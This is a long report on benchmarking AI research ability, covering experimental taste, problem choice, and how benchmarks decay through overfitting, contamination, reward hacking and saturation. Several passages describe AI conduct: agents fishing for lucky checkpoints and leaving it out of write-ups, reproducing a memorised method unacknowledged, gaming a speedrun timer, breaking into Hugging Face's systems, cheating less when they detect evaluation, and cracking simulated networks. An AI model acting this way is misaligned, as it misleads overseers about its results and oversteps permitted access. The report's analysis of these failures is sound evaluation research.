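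A developer could instead let the model choose its own problem and then reward it for the result. But a 1% lower loss on one problem and three more points on another have no common unit, so someone would have to decide how much reward each should earn. Otherwise, the model would earn the most by choosing problems where high scores are easy to get.

### Experimental taste as a saving of compute

TasteVal is a benchmark of eight research tasks, ranging from choosing training data to making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that future models can't learn the answers, but they published one they left out of the benchmark. In that task, the researcher must choose 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. The model design and training script are fixed, and the score is the average loss across the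 languages. The pool has 1.2 billion tokens of German but only 12 million of Zulu, so the researcher has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu text and how strictly to filter the German.

The model under test only describes experiments in words, so that its judgement can be measured separately from coding skill. A fixed second model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 and reports the results. A monitor checks that each description is specific enough for the coding model to follow without making research decisions. The model under test sees its score on validation data, but its final result depends on test data it never sees. It can use up to 40 hours of chip time within 120 hours.

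Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, who worked with the same coding model under the same limits. The experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two of them attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The main measure compares how much compute the expert and the model need to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's chip-hours / model's chip-hours

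Suppose the expert finishes with a score of 1 after 40 hours, and the model first reaches 1 after 20 hours. The multiplier is 40 / 20 = 2, even if the model goes on to finish at 1.5. If the model does worse than the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. For example, if the model took all 40 hours to reach its final score and the expert reached that score in 10, the multiplier is 10 / 40 = 0.25. A multiplier of 2 means getting the same result in half the time on the same chip, which isn't the same as needing half as many chips, because experiments that run side by side can't learn from each other's results.

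The best of the 20 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Among the best models available at each time, the multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since. The confidence intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude between them. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore trust the trend more than any single model's number.

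The final scores show no such acceleration. Relative to the expert's final score, they have doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period. The two measures can diverge because progress on a task usually slows down. Suppose an expert scores 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40, and a model is always ahead by 0.1. The model reaches 1.0 after 20 hours, so its multiplier is 2, although its final score is only 10% higher. Small improvements in judgement can therefore save a lot of compute without producing much better results. A company that is short of chips would value the saving, but the final scores are a better guide to whether models can find things that people can't.

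The strongest experts were still better at telling a real gain from noise. In their first experiment, they measured how much identical runs varied, and they later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed, although stronger models in Prime Intellect's speedrun did repeat experiments with borderline results. Fable 5.1 also bundled several training runs into one experiment, so it rarely abandoned an idea partway through.

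Experimental taste also includes knowing which experiments to skip. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from each experiment's description and the earlier results in the same attempt. The best models' error is about halfway between the error from assuming that the last score will repeat and the smallest error that random variation allows.

### How much the score itself helps

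One objection is that TasteVal measures how efficiently a model can raise a number, which is only a small part of taste. In August 2026, before TasteVal existed, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* criticised most tests of automated research for giving agents a fixed metric. Raising a metric doesn't require an agent to choose hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question or recognise that it should start over. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) makes a similar distinction between TasteVal, where people supply the problem, and an experiment in which agents choose what to test.

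Jaffe and Sherburn accept much of this. They deliberately made the tasks easy to verify, with scoring that usually takes under ten minutes and has little noise. They also think progress on the benchmark has come mainly from "shallow and moderate optimization", such as tuning settings and adapting known methods. A model checked 540 of the final submissions against the literature, and none had a new structural component, nor did any of about 1,600 experiments from the best attempts.

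But the experts didn't invent anything either. About 20% of their submissions tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% changed a part. Perhaps 40 hours on one chip is too little time for invention, or the tasks don't require it. Either way, the models' lack of inventions doesn't show that they have worse research taste than the experts.

The better evidence for the objection comes from four tasks on which Jaffe and Sherburn hid the metric and the validation data. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts had worked with the metric. Still, the drop of about half suggests that much of the multiplier depends on having a clear score.

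In almost every attempt, the models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, but results on that data often predicted the final score poorly. Capability researchers also often have to build an imperfect measure before they can improve anything.

The objection seems right about problem choice, which TasteVal leaves out. But the benchmark still measures some judgement, because someone who can run only a few dozen experiments has to choose them well, even with a perfectly accurate score as a guide.

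### Six days on an open question

Opus 4.8 is a useful comparison because it has worked both with and without a score. When tested on TasteVal, it had a multiplier of 0.84, close to the expert level. In the test on two unpublished papers, a team led by Princeton researchers gave it only a research question.

The team calls this method a shadow evaluation, because the agent works on the same question as a paper it can't read. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is working on data unlike what it has seen before. For each question, the agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on model calls, plus credit for chips. The papers' authors then graded its work as if it were a submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave it 2 out of 6 on personas and 1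 out of 6 on tabular data, both clear rejections.

The authors thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested these ideas on small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand, then dropped the ideas when the results were poor. On the tabular question, the agent rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours. It had 110 hours left but wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. On the personas question, it planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five.

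These are failures of experimental taste, since people had chosen the question. On TasteVal, the agent would have had a score showing how far it still had to go. Here it had to work out for itself whether an experiment failed because the idea was bad or because the experiment was too small. The settings also differ in other ways, such as the need to write a paper, so the missing score may not explain the whole gap.

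The agents received feedback from AI reviewers, which raised many of the same problems as the human experts. Over about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing better experiments. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if models recognise bad research more easily than they avoid it, their reviews could serve as training rewards. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as reliable.

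Two papers are far too few to estimate how often agents fail at such work. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the team's core members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which could have affected the design. The original authors spent months on their papers and used more computing power than the agents, but the agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, and the graders objected mainly to the agents' reasoning and choice of data.

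The team repeated the tabular question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. This agent used real data but made most of the same mistakes, and it used up its whole model budget in just over two days. The team couldn't test Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. Multipliers on TasteVal have risen quickly, so a newer model might do much better, and the team plans to test several.

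### Choosing what to work on

Tests of problem choice need a standard for a good choice, and the available standards are all weak. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) uses the preferences of experienced researchers. The benchmark, built at Anthropic, has 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, all written by Opus 4.6. A model must predict which proposal in each pair a researcher preferred. Other researchers agree with these preferences about 77% of the time. Fable 5 got 60%, while the other models ranged from 41% to a little above 50% and did no better than chance. With 92 pairs, the standard error of a random guesser's score is about 5 percentage points, so Fable 5 is only about two standard errors above guessing.

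At first, the researchers hardly agreed with each other. When two of them compared proposals for the same question, their preferences matched 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after Baig and colleagues had pairs of researchers discuss their ratings and kept only the judgements the researchers were strongly confident in. The benchmark also leaves out pairs of proposals whose ratings differed by less than two points on a five-point scale. The 77% figure therefore describes unusually clear cases, and models might look closer to people on ordinary ones.

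In the recorded discussions, about 23% of the researchers' disagreements came from different expectations about empirical matters, such as how well a technique would generalise. Another 21% came from giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty, and 17% from someone misreading a proposal. Experiments could settle many of the disagreements about generalisation, but not those about how much novelty should count. Capability researchers may agree more often than these ten safety researchers did, since they can more easily test whether an idea worked.

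*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) tested whether models could pick the next step that a machine-learning paper's authors had proposed. Models saw the project's results and chose between that step and one from a similar paper. Eight models, all older than Fable 5, chose the authors' step in 45% to 67.5% of the pairs. A choice counted only if the model made it with the options in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. In a small pilot, people who saw just one order chose the authors' step 61% of the time. Always picking the option most similar in wording to the project would score 80%, higher than any of the models, so the test probably doesn't measure taste very well.

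*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' research proposals with what whole research communities later published. The agents saw the literature of four areas up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. Another model then checked whether the proposals shared features such as a problem, motivation or approach with papers published in 2026, giving more weight to rare matches. On this measure, the 2026 papers overlap with each other by about 12% on average. The agents' proposals overlap with those papers by roughly 2%, which is 18% of the papers' own level.

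The proposals matched the papers' problems and motivations much more often than their approaches and research plans. Problem choice may therefore be the easier part for models, at least when they can see which directions are already popular. But this kind of matching favours proposals that follow popular directions, and people writing in 2026 knew about events that the agents didn't. The results also didn't track the models' general ability well. In machine-learning systems, agents that chose their own topics scored 4.3% with Llama 4 Scout, from April 2025, and only 1.4% with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, from July 2026. Several of the models were small and cheap, so the strongest ones might do better.

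Zhong and colleagues tested whether proposals that matched no paper were good ideas that people had overlooked. They had experts rate proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The experts rated the unmatched proposals lowest, so most of these were probably weaker ideas.

Kanke let agents propose experiments and then attempted all of them, which avoided having to choose a single correct answer. Six models from 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, each read seven recent papers on language processing. They proposed 415 small experiments, predicted the results and ranked their proposals. Three models judged 194 of the experiments to be sound, valuable and new. Of these, 73 also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. But only about 5% of the experiments opened a new direction, and 44% matched an obvious follow-up that a model had listed after reading only the paper.

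The rankings were less useful. An agent's top-ranked experiment matched the judges' top choice more often than a random pick would, but Kanke found no evidence that it was a better choice than the first one the agent had written down. Seven papers are a small sample, and the judges were also models, so they may miss the same things the agents do.

Poor ranking would matter more on large models, where running every experiment would be less practical. These experiments were short enough to run them all. Each could use a chip for at most 45 minutes, so running all 415 once would take up to about 310 chip-hours.

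### Whether skill at scored tasks carries over

If training on crisp tasks also improved judgement on fuzzy ones, developers wouldn't need to train that judgement separately. Training carries over well from some crisp tasks to others. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning on 1,700 coding tasks improved a model's results on six other benchmarks by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. On tasks the model solved only after this training, the earlier version had often tested its work too narrowly or checked it against an unreliable reference. The agents in the shadow evaluations made similar mistakes, so better coding habits might also help with experiments.

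Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, directly tested whether training on crisp tasks improves performance on fuzzy ones. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 mathematics problems, with a reward for correct final answers. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended conversation, rose from 4.3% to 29.9%. Another copy, trained on 5,000 conversation prompts with rewards from a model that predicts human preferences, reached 61.2%. A model trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers, from many subjects, reached only 30.3%.

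Training on conversation carried over to mathematics much better than the reverse. It raised accuracy on a mathematics test from 71.6% to 79.2%, almost matching the 79.8% from training on mathematics. Conversation isn't research, and these were small models, so the exact numbers may not apply to research agents. But the experiment suggests that training on crisp tasks improves fuzzy skills up to a point, and that improving them further requires rewarding those skills directly.

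The research benchmarks fit this pattern. Jaffe and Sherburn think experimental taste may have improved as a by-product of general progress, since companies may not be training for it directly yet. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 are skilled at coding and mathematics but still perform close to chance on TASTE, where there is no score to work towards.

### Training taste directly

Citations can be used to score problem choice, though they accumulate slowly and reflect popularity as well as quality. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. They rewarded models for picking the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. A 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above that of the much larger GPT-5.4. The model also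 improved on papers from after the training period and at predicting which of two conference submissions had better reviews. The gains remained when the researchers compared papers linked to the same academic, so the model hadn't just learned to recognise famous authors.

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller judge to train a model that proposes ideas. The model wrote several ideas for each paper, and each idea's reward was the share of the others that it beat. After training, the 30-billion-parameter model's ideas beat those of its untrained version in 81.5% of comparisons. However, other language models picked the winners from titles and abstracts, and nobody ran the experiments. Training could have taught the model to write abstracts that sound important. Even if the ideas would attract citations, a company that wants better models cares more about whether they work.

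Expert preferences are closer to what a particular research team wants, but they cost much more to collect. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two PhD researchers each rate 2,000 ideas, then trained a reward model on each person's ratings. On new pairs of ideas, the models predicted their own researcher's preferences 77% and 80% of the time and the other researcher's about 75% of the time, so most of what they had learned was common to both people. Reward models trained on language models' ratings predicted the two researchers' preferences only 46% to 67% of the time.

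Whether the ideas themselves improved is less certain. Gu and colleagues used the reward models to train a small model that writes ideas, and asked the two researchers to compare its ideas with those of GPT-4.1. One preferred the trained model's idea in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17. Someone choosing at random would have about a 10% chance of picking the trained model's idea at least 19 times. GPT-4.1 is also old by now, though it is probably much larger than the trained model, which has 8 billion parameters.

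A rubric gives more detailed feedback than a single preference. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had a language model extract research goals from published papers and write a rubric for each goal, listing ten things a good plan should include. A model then wrote a plan for each goal, and a frozen copy of it graded the plan to provide the training reward. The copy could grade usefully because it had the rubric, which the planner didn't see. Machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of goals, and approved 84% of the rubric items.

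This is the clearest gain of the three, and human judges, rather than other models, assessed it. But it reflects skill at designing experiments more than at choosing problems, because the goal comes from the paper. The rubric is also based on the paper's own approach, so a good plan that takes a different one may score poorly.

None of these teams checked whether the preferred ideas or plans led to better results. This matters because, in an earlier study that Kanke recounts, experts rated language models' ideas as more novel than people's, but the models' overall advantage disappeared once researchers carried the ideas out. Rewarding actual results avoids this problem, but it can make a model too cautious, as Si and colleagues found on the speedrun.

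## How benchmarks stop being informative: overfitting, gaming and saturation

Rewarding results works only if scores rise when, and only when, the research improves. A score can rise although the model or method is no better, perhaps because somebody picked a lucky run or found a way around the task. A model can also improve while its score hardly changes, because the score was already near the maximum. A developer may then adopt useless changes or discard good ones.

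### Testing on the same data again and again

A held-out test set gives a fair estimate of performance on new data as long as nobody uses its results to choose models or methods. Public benchmarks break this condition by design, because researchers test on the same data, see each other's scores and build on whatever did well. Together they test on that data thousands of times, even if each team does so only once.

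In the worst case, using test scores to build new submissions can raise a score above chance without any knowledge of the subject. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and someone submits 1,000 sets of random answers. The scores average 50%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The person then reverses every set that scored below 50%, so that each set agrees with the answer key slightly more often than chance. A majority vote of all the sets on each question combines these small advantages and scores about 60% on this test, although the same method would still get only 50% on new questions. Keeping the best of the 1,000 sets would have given about 51.6%, so most of the false gain comes from using the scores to build the next submission.

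Blum and Hardt (2015), who describe an attack of this kind in *The Ladder*, propose a leaderboard that gives away less. It shows a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. Almost every random submission then reveals nothing. They prove that, with a suitable margin, the top score on the board stays close to the true performance of the best submission so far, however cleverly people use the feedback. For k submissions and n test questions, the error is at most a constant times

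(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

This grows very slowly with the number of submissions, but halving it takes about eight times as many questions.

In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) protect a researcher's own held-out data in a similar way. Whenever the researcher asks how well an idea performs, an algorithm compares the answers from the training data and the held-out data. If they roughly agree, it reports the training answer, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If they differ, the researcher has overfitted, and the algorithm reports the held-out answer with random noise added. The number of questions it can answer accurately grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided it doesn't detect too many cases of overfitting. The number of cases allowed grows roughly with the square of the set's size, and a researcher who reaches that limit needs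 fresh data.

Neither method helps once the test answers are public, as they are for many benchmarks. But ordinary reuse has done less damage than the worst case suggests. For years, researchers compared image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing models scored 11 to 14 points lower on it, but their ranking stayed almost the same, and the better models led by even more than on the old test. If years of reuse had produced false progress, the newest models should have lost the most. The new images were probably harder, and Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced most of the drop to a statistical bias in how the replication selected them (*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*,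 2020).

This is good evidence that benchmark rankings can remain reliable through a decade of competition between people. It's weaker evidence that they would remain reliable with research agents, which test far more often. Prime Intellect's two speedrun agents did about 10,000 runs in two weeks, and Anthropic's weak-to-strong agents could submit predictions for scoring an unlimited number of times.

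### Picking the luckiest run

Because results vary with the random seed, a developer who runs many experiments will get some good scores by luck. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 equally good runs beats the mean by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, the best of 100 by about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 by about 3.2. With a standard deviation of half a point, the best of 100 runs would seem to improve on the baseline by about 1.25 points even if none of the changes being tested had any effect.

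Luck can also hide a real improvement. Suppose 100 changes are useless and one raises the score by half a point, which is one standard deviation. If the developer tries each change once, the useful one gets the highest score only about 8% of the time. Developers usually address this by rerunning the leading candidates with new seeds, since a lucky run's advantage tends to disappear. METR used this method to find that the apparent speedrun gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 weren't real.

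A company that needs one good model can reasonably train ten and keep the one that scores best, because part of that model's luck came from its training and will stay with it. But the company can't credit the training method for the high score, and should expect an average result from the next run.

Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a training method. Owen and Bye report that when Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol struggled to make progress, they reran almost identical training runs so that random variation would raise their best score. The transcripts show that both models recognised that this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Epoch left these gains out of the final result because the task was to find a better technique. It could exclude them only because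 it had the transcripts, which readers of a paper usually don't have.

Stronger models may be getting better at avoiding accidental overfitting. On TasteVal, the benchmark of experimental taste, Jaffe and Sherburn measured the gap between the validation and hidden-test scores of each model's chosen submission. The gap was smallest for the weakest and strongest models and much larger for those in between. A plausible explanation is that weak models hardly optimise at all, while middling ones optimise hard without checking whether gains are real. The agent's setup also seems to matter. When Opus 4.8 wrote its own code instead of passing instructions to a coding model, it did about three times as many training runs and was slightly more likely to overfit to noise in the validation score.

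### Answers in the training data

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test questions or their answers. It's hard to avoid, because developers train on much of the public internet, which is the source of many benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI selected from the original SWE-bench in August 2024. Each task comes from a real problem that someone had already fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix, and it passes if its changes satisfy hidden automatic tests.

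OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test for contamination in which GPT-5 prompted three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task to reveal what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

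Memorization helps a model most on tasks it can't solve through skill alone. In one task, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the description didn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from the project's release notes. It also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those tasks account for 6.2 points on the 500-task benchmark, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months.

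Contamination also affects tests of research ability. In Epoch's test, GPT-6 Astra partly rebuilt a published method, SDPO, from memory. Its write-up didn't mention SDPO, although the model had searched the starting code for that name.

### Getting the score without doing the task

Reward hacking means raising the score in a way the task didn't intend. It was common in the CIFAR image-classification speedrun, where every model tested tried to change what the timing program measured, according to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*. Fable was more persistent and inventive about this than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it seemed to treat some of its tricks as legitimate and others as not. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to break a board game benchmark. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, they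 were apparently trying to learn how their evaluation was scored.

Reward hacking is a bigger problem when the score is also a training signal. Suppose seven of eight attempts do honest work and earn 0.5, while one cheats and earns 1. GRPO, which compares each attempt with the group's average, gives the cheating attempt an advantage of about +2.6 and each honest one about −0.4. Training then makes cheating more likely and honest work less likely.

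Careful design seems to reduce gaming a lot. Jaffe and Sherburn had an agent based on Opus 5.5 inspect every submission on TasteVal, with access to the full transcripts and logs, and confirmed each suspected case themselves. They found no reward hacking in the final submissions of Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.0 at its highest reasoning setting. Among the other models, the rate was as high as 10%. The most common violation, training on the validation data, accounted for a third of the invalid submissions. The team discarded invalid submissions and scored the best valid one instead. They attribute the low rates partly to prompts and environments designed to discourage cheating, so rates may be higher on hastily built tests. An auditing agent could also miss subtle tricks, especially when checking a model as capable as itself.

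An audit may also find no cheating because the models expected to be audited. Jaffe and Sherburn found that Fable 5.1 discussed a "grader" or "verifier" in about half of the 16 runs they examined, and usually took the stricter view of what the grader would allow. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested this more directly with a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding a sentence that called the task part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's rate of taking shortcuts from 34% to 7%, but cut Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This result is tentative because the work took only a couple of days and the comparison used a single task. If the pattern is general, benchmarks will increasingly underestimate how much models cheat in ordinary research.

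### Less to see near the ceiling

Saturation is a different problem, because it can make a perfectly honest score uninformative. A simple model that exam designers use shows why. It gives each test-taker an ability a and each question a difficulty d, and makes the chance of a correct answer

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. As ability rises further, the chance approaches 100% more and more slowly.

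On a benchmark of 500 equally difficult questions, an increase in ability of 0.49 log-odds raises a score of 50% to 62%, but a score of 95% only to 97%. The standard error, which measures how much a score varies by chance with the choice of questions, is about 2.2 points at 50% and 1 point at 95%. The gain is more than five standard errors in the middle of the range but only about two near the top. Detecting the gain near the top as clearly would take nearly eight times as many questions, or about 3,900. In a comparison of two models, both scores are uncertain, so the gain near the top is only about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference.

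The formula is symmetrical, so a benchmark that is far too hard is as uninformative as one that is far too easy. An increase in ability that moves a score from 3% to 5% is also easy to miss.

Real benchmarks stay useful for longer because they mix easy and hard questions, and the hard ones still separate good models when all of them solve the easy ones. But a model that scores 95% on 500 questions has only 25 left to get right, and those 25 may be unusual. For a developer choosing between two training methods, a saturated benchmark is as uninformative as a training task that every attempt solves.

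### Wrong answers and broken tests

The highest score that an always-correct model can get is usually below 100%, because benchmarks contain mistakes. If 3% of the questions have a wrong answer in the key, a model that is always right scores 97%. A model can score higher only by making the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key. These mistakes are getting harder to avoid. In ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained*, Florian Brand of Prime Intellect says that benchmark builders first hired undergraduates to write questions, then doctoral students, and then experts in each field. AI models have begun to catch the experts' mistakes.

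SWE-bench Verified had this problem as well as contamination. OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved 138 of the benchmark's tasks over 64 attempts, and the company asked at least six experienced engineers to examine each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. Some hidden tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a specific function name. Others checked for fixes to problems that weren't part of the task.

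That comes to about 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass them, the real ceiling was about 83.6%. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's analysis in February 2026. That rise corresponds to an increase in ability of 0.35 on the scale above if the ceiling was 100%, but 1.25 if it was 83.6%. The models may therefore have been improving quickly even though their scores rose slowly.

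However, the best score later reached 93.9%. To score that high, a model must pass more than 50 of the 82 flawed tasks. It might guess what the tests required or remember the original fixes, and some of the flaws may have been less serious than the engineers thought. At this level, the score alone can't show whether an improvement comes from better programming or more contamination. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

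The replacement soon had similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Models could still score well above 70% because some of the broken tasks had tests too weak to reject incomplete solutions. Such errors raise scores, and a benchmark can contain them alongside errors that make tasks impossible to pass.

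### How long benchmarks last

OpenAI decided to stop using SWE-bench Verified 18 months after its release, a fairly typical lifespan for a good benchmark. In a podcast on whether benchmarks are doomed, Epoch AI researchers say that most now last only months, and very good ones a year or two. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, cites GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that experts wrote and checked against each other. It came out in late 2023, and he thinks models saturated it only in the winter of 2025. It was still unsaturated when reasoning models arrived, although they quickly saturated several mathematics benchmarks.

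The ability scale roughly explains why benchmarks commonly last a year or two. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a gain of about 2.6 on that scale. At that rate, a score takes about 16 months to go from 10% to 95%. This estimate assumes that the benchmark is sound and progress is steady, and neither is quite true. It still shows that making a benchmark somewhat harder extends its useful life by a limited amount, since starting at 5% instead of 10% would add a little over two months.

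The most systematic study is by Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They examined 60 text benchmarks and compared the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = e^(−R²)

SE is the estimated standard error of the difference. If the top five models have almost equal scores, R is close to 0 and the saturation index S is close to 1. S was at least 0.7, which the team counts as high, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and at least 0.9 for 14 of them.

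These numbers depend heavily on how the team calculated the standard error. Test sizes ranged from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, and the team didn't want the largest benchmarks to dominate, so it treated each test as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions. Suppose the best model scores 95% on 500 questions and the fifth-best scores 93%. The team's method gives an index of 0.92, which is very high, while using all 500 questions gives 0.17, which is low. When the team checked the effect of this choice, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. The index can also be high when all the top models do equally badly, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. The finding that nearly half are saturated is therefore less reliable than the comparisons between benchmarks.

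About 43% of the benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old. The difference is small and not statistically significant. It may also understate the effect of age, since the study included only benchmarks with up-to-date results, and researchers tend to stop testing new models on benchmarks that are no longer informative. Larger tests were less saturated, as one would expect, because their scores have smaller standard errors. Keeping test questions private can prevent contamination, but a benchmark can still saturate as models get better at the task. Private questions made no clear difference to saturation in the study, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had them, which is too few to conclude much.

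### Two simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) saw saturation unusually clearly in 2026 because it had tried to build a test that would last. AISI tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks. One test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company, from exploring the network to taking it over, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Because AISI counts the steps each model completes, the test was informative before any model could finish it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in April 2026. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

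The network had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and AISI warned that such tests would soon stop separating the strongest models. Engadget reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building a much harder test, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it. Unlike earlier tests, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, but Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that by 1 December, GPT-6.2 Astra had broken in on all 12 of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 of its completed attempts.

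A misconfigured router made the test easier than AISI had intended by letting the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. The result may therefore exaggerate how well the models would do against a real company. Even so, the jump is striking for a test that its builders expected to last into the next year.

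Among these three models, Zero Energy went from no successes to all successes with no informative period in between. A test with a single pass-or-fail goal is prone to this because it is informative only around one level of ability. The success rate doesn't distinguish the two newer models. Twelve successes out of twelve are also compatible with a true success rate of only about 78%, so the test can't show how reliable the better model is. Time and cost still separate the two. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

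Burnham argues that a benchmark can be valuable even if models have saturated it by the time it comes out, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a definite result. Zero Energy is a good example, because it showed governments that AI can break into a fairly well-protected network. They would have learned much less from a test that no model could pass. But a saturated benchmark doesn't help a developer looking for a 2% improvement, who needs a test that is sensitive to small changes.

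### One scale for many benchmarks

If each benchmark stays informative for a year or two, no single one can measure progress over five years. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. The basic idea is to compare old and new benchmarks using models tested on both. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes this as stitching benchmarks together.

The statistical model is close to the exam formula above. Each AI model has one capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, k, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is

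1 / (1 + e^−k(C − D))

A computer program then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores together.

Suppose three models take two benchmarks, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. The results might look like this:

| Model | Older benchmark | Newer benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 2% |
| B | 88% | 12% |
| C | 98% | 50% |

The older benchmark measures the distance between A and B well, because both are far from the ceiling. By the formula, they are 2 units apart. On the newer benchmark, B and C are also 2 units apart, so C is 4 units above A. Neither benchmark alone could measure that distance reliably, because on each one either A or C scores close to the top or the bottom. Once models saturate the older benchmark, it no longer helps rank new ones, but its results still fix the positions of the old ones.

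The index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, as on the Celsius scale, so a model with an index of 150 isn't 50% more capable than one with 100. The scale can show whether progress is speeding up and how it relates to other measurements. Individual benchmarks level off by design, but in October 2026 Stewart reported that the index was still climbing without a break. Jaffe and Sherburn used the index to ask whether experimental taste is just keeping pace with general capability. Up to GPT-5.2, which has an index of 153.5, the compute multiplier on TasteVal doubled with every 15.7 index points. Since then it has doubled with every 4.6 points. Experimental taste has therefore grown faster than expected from the models' general improvement, at least on TasteVal's eight tasks.

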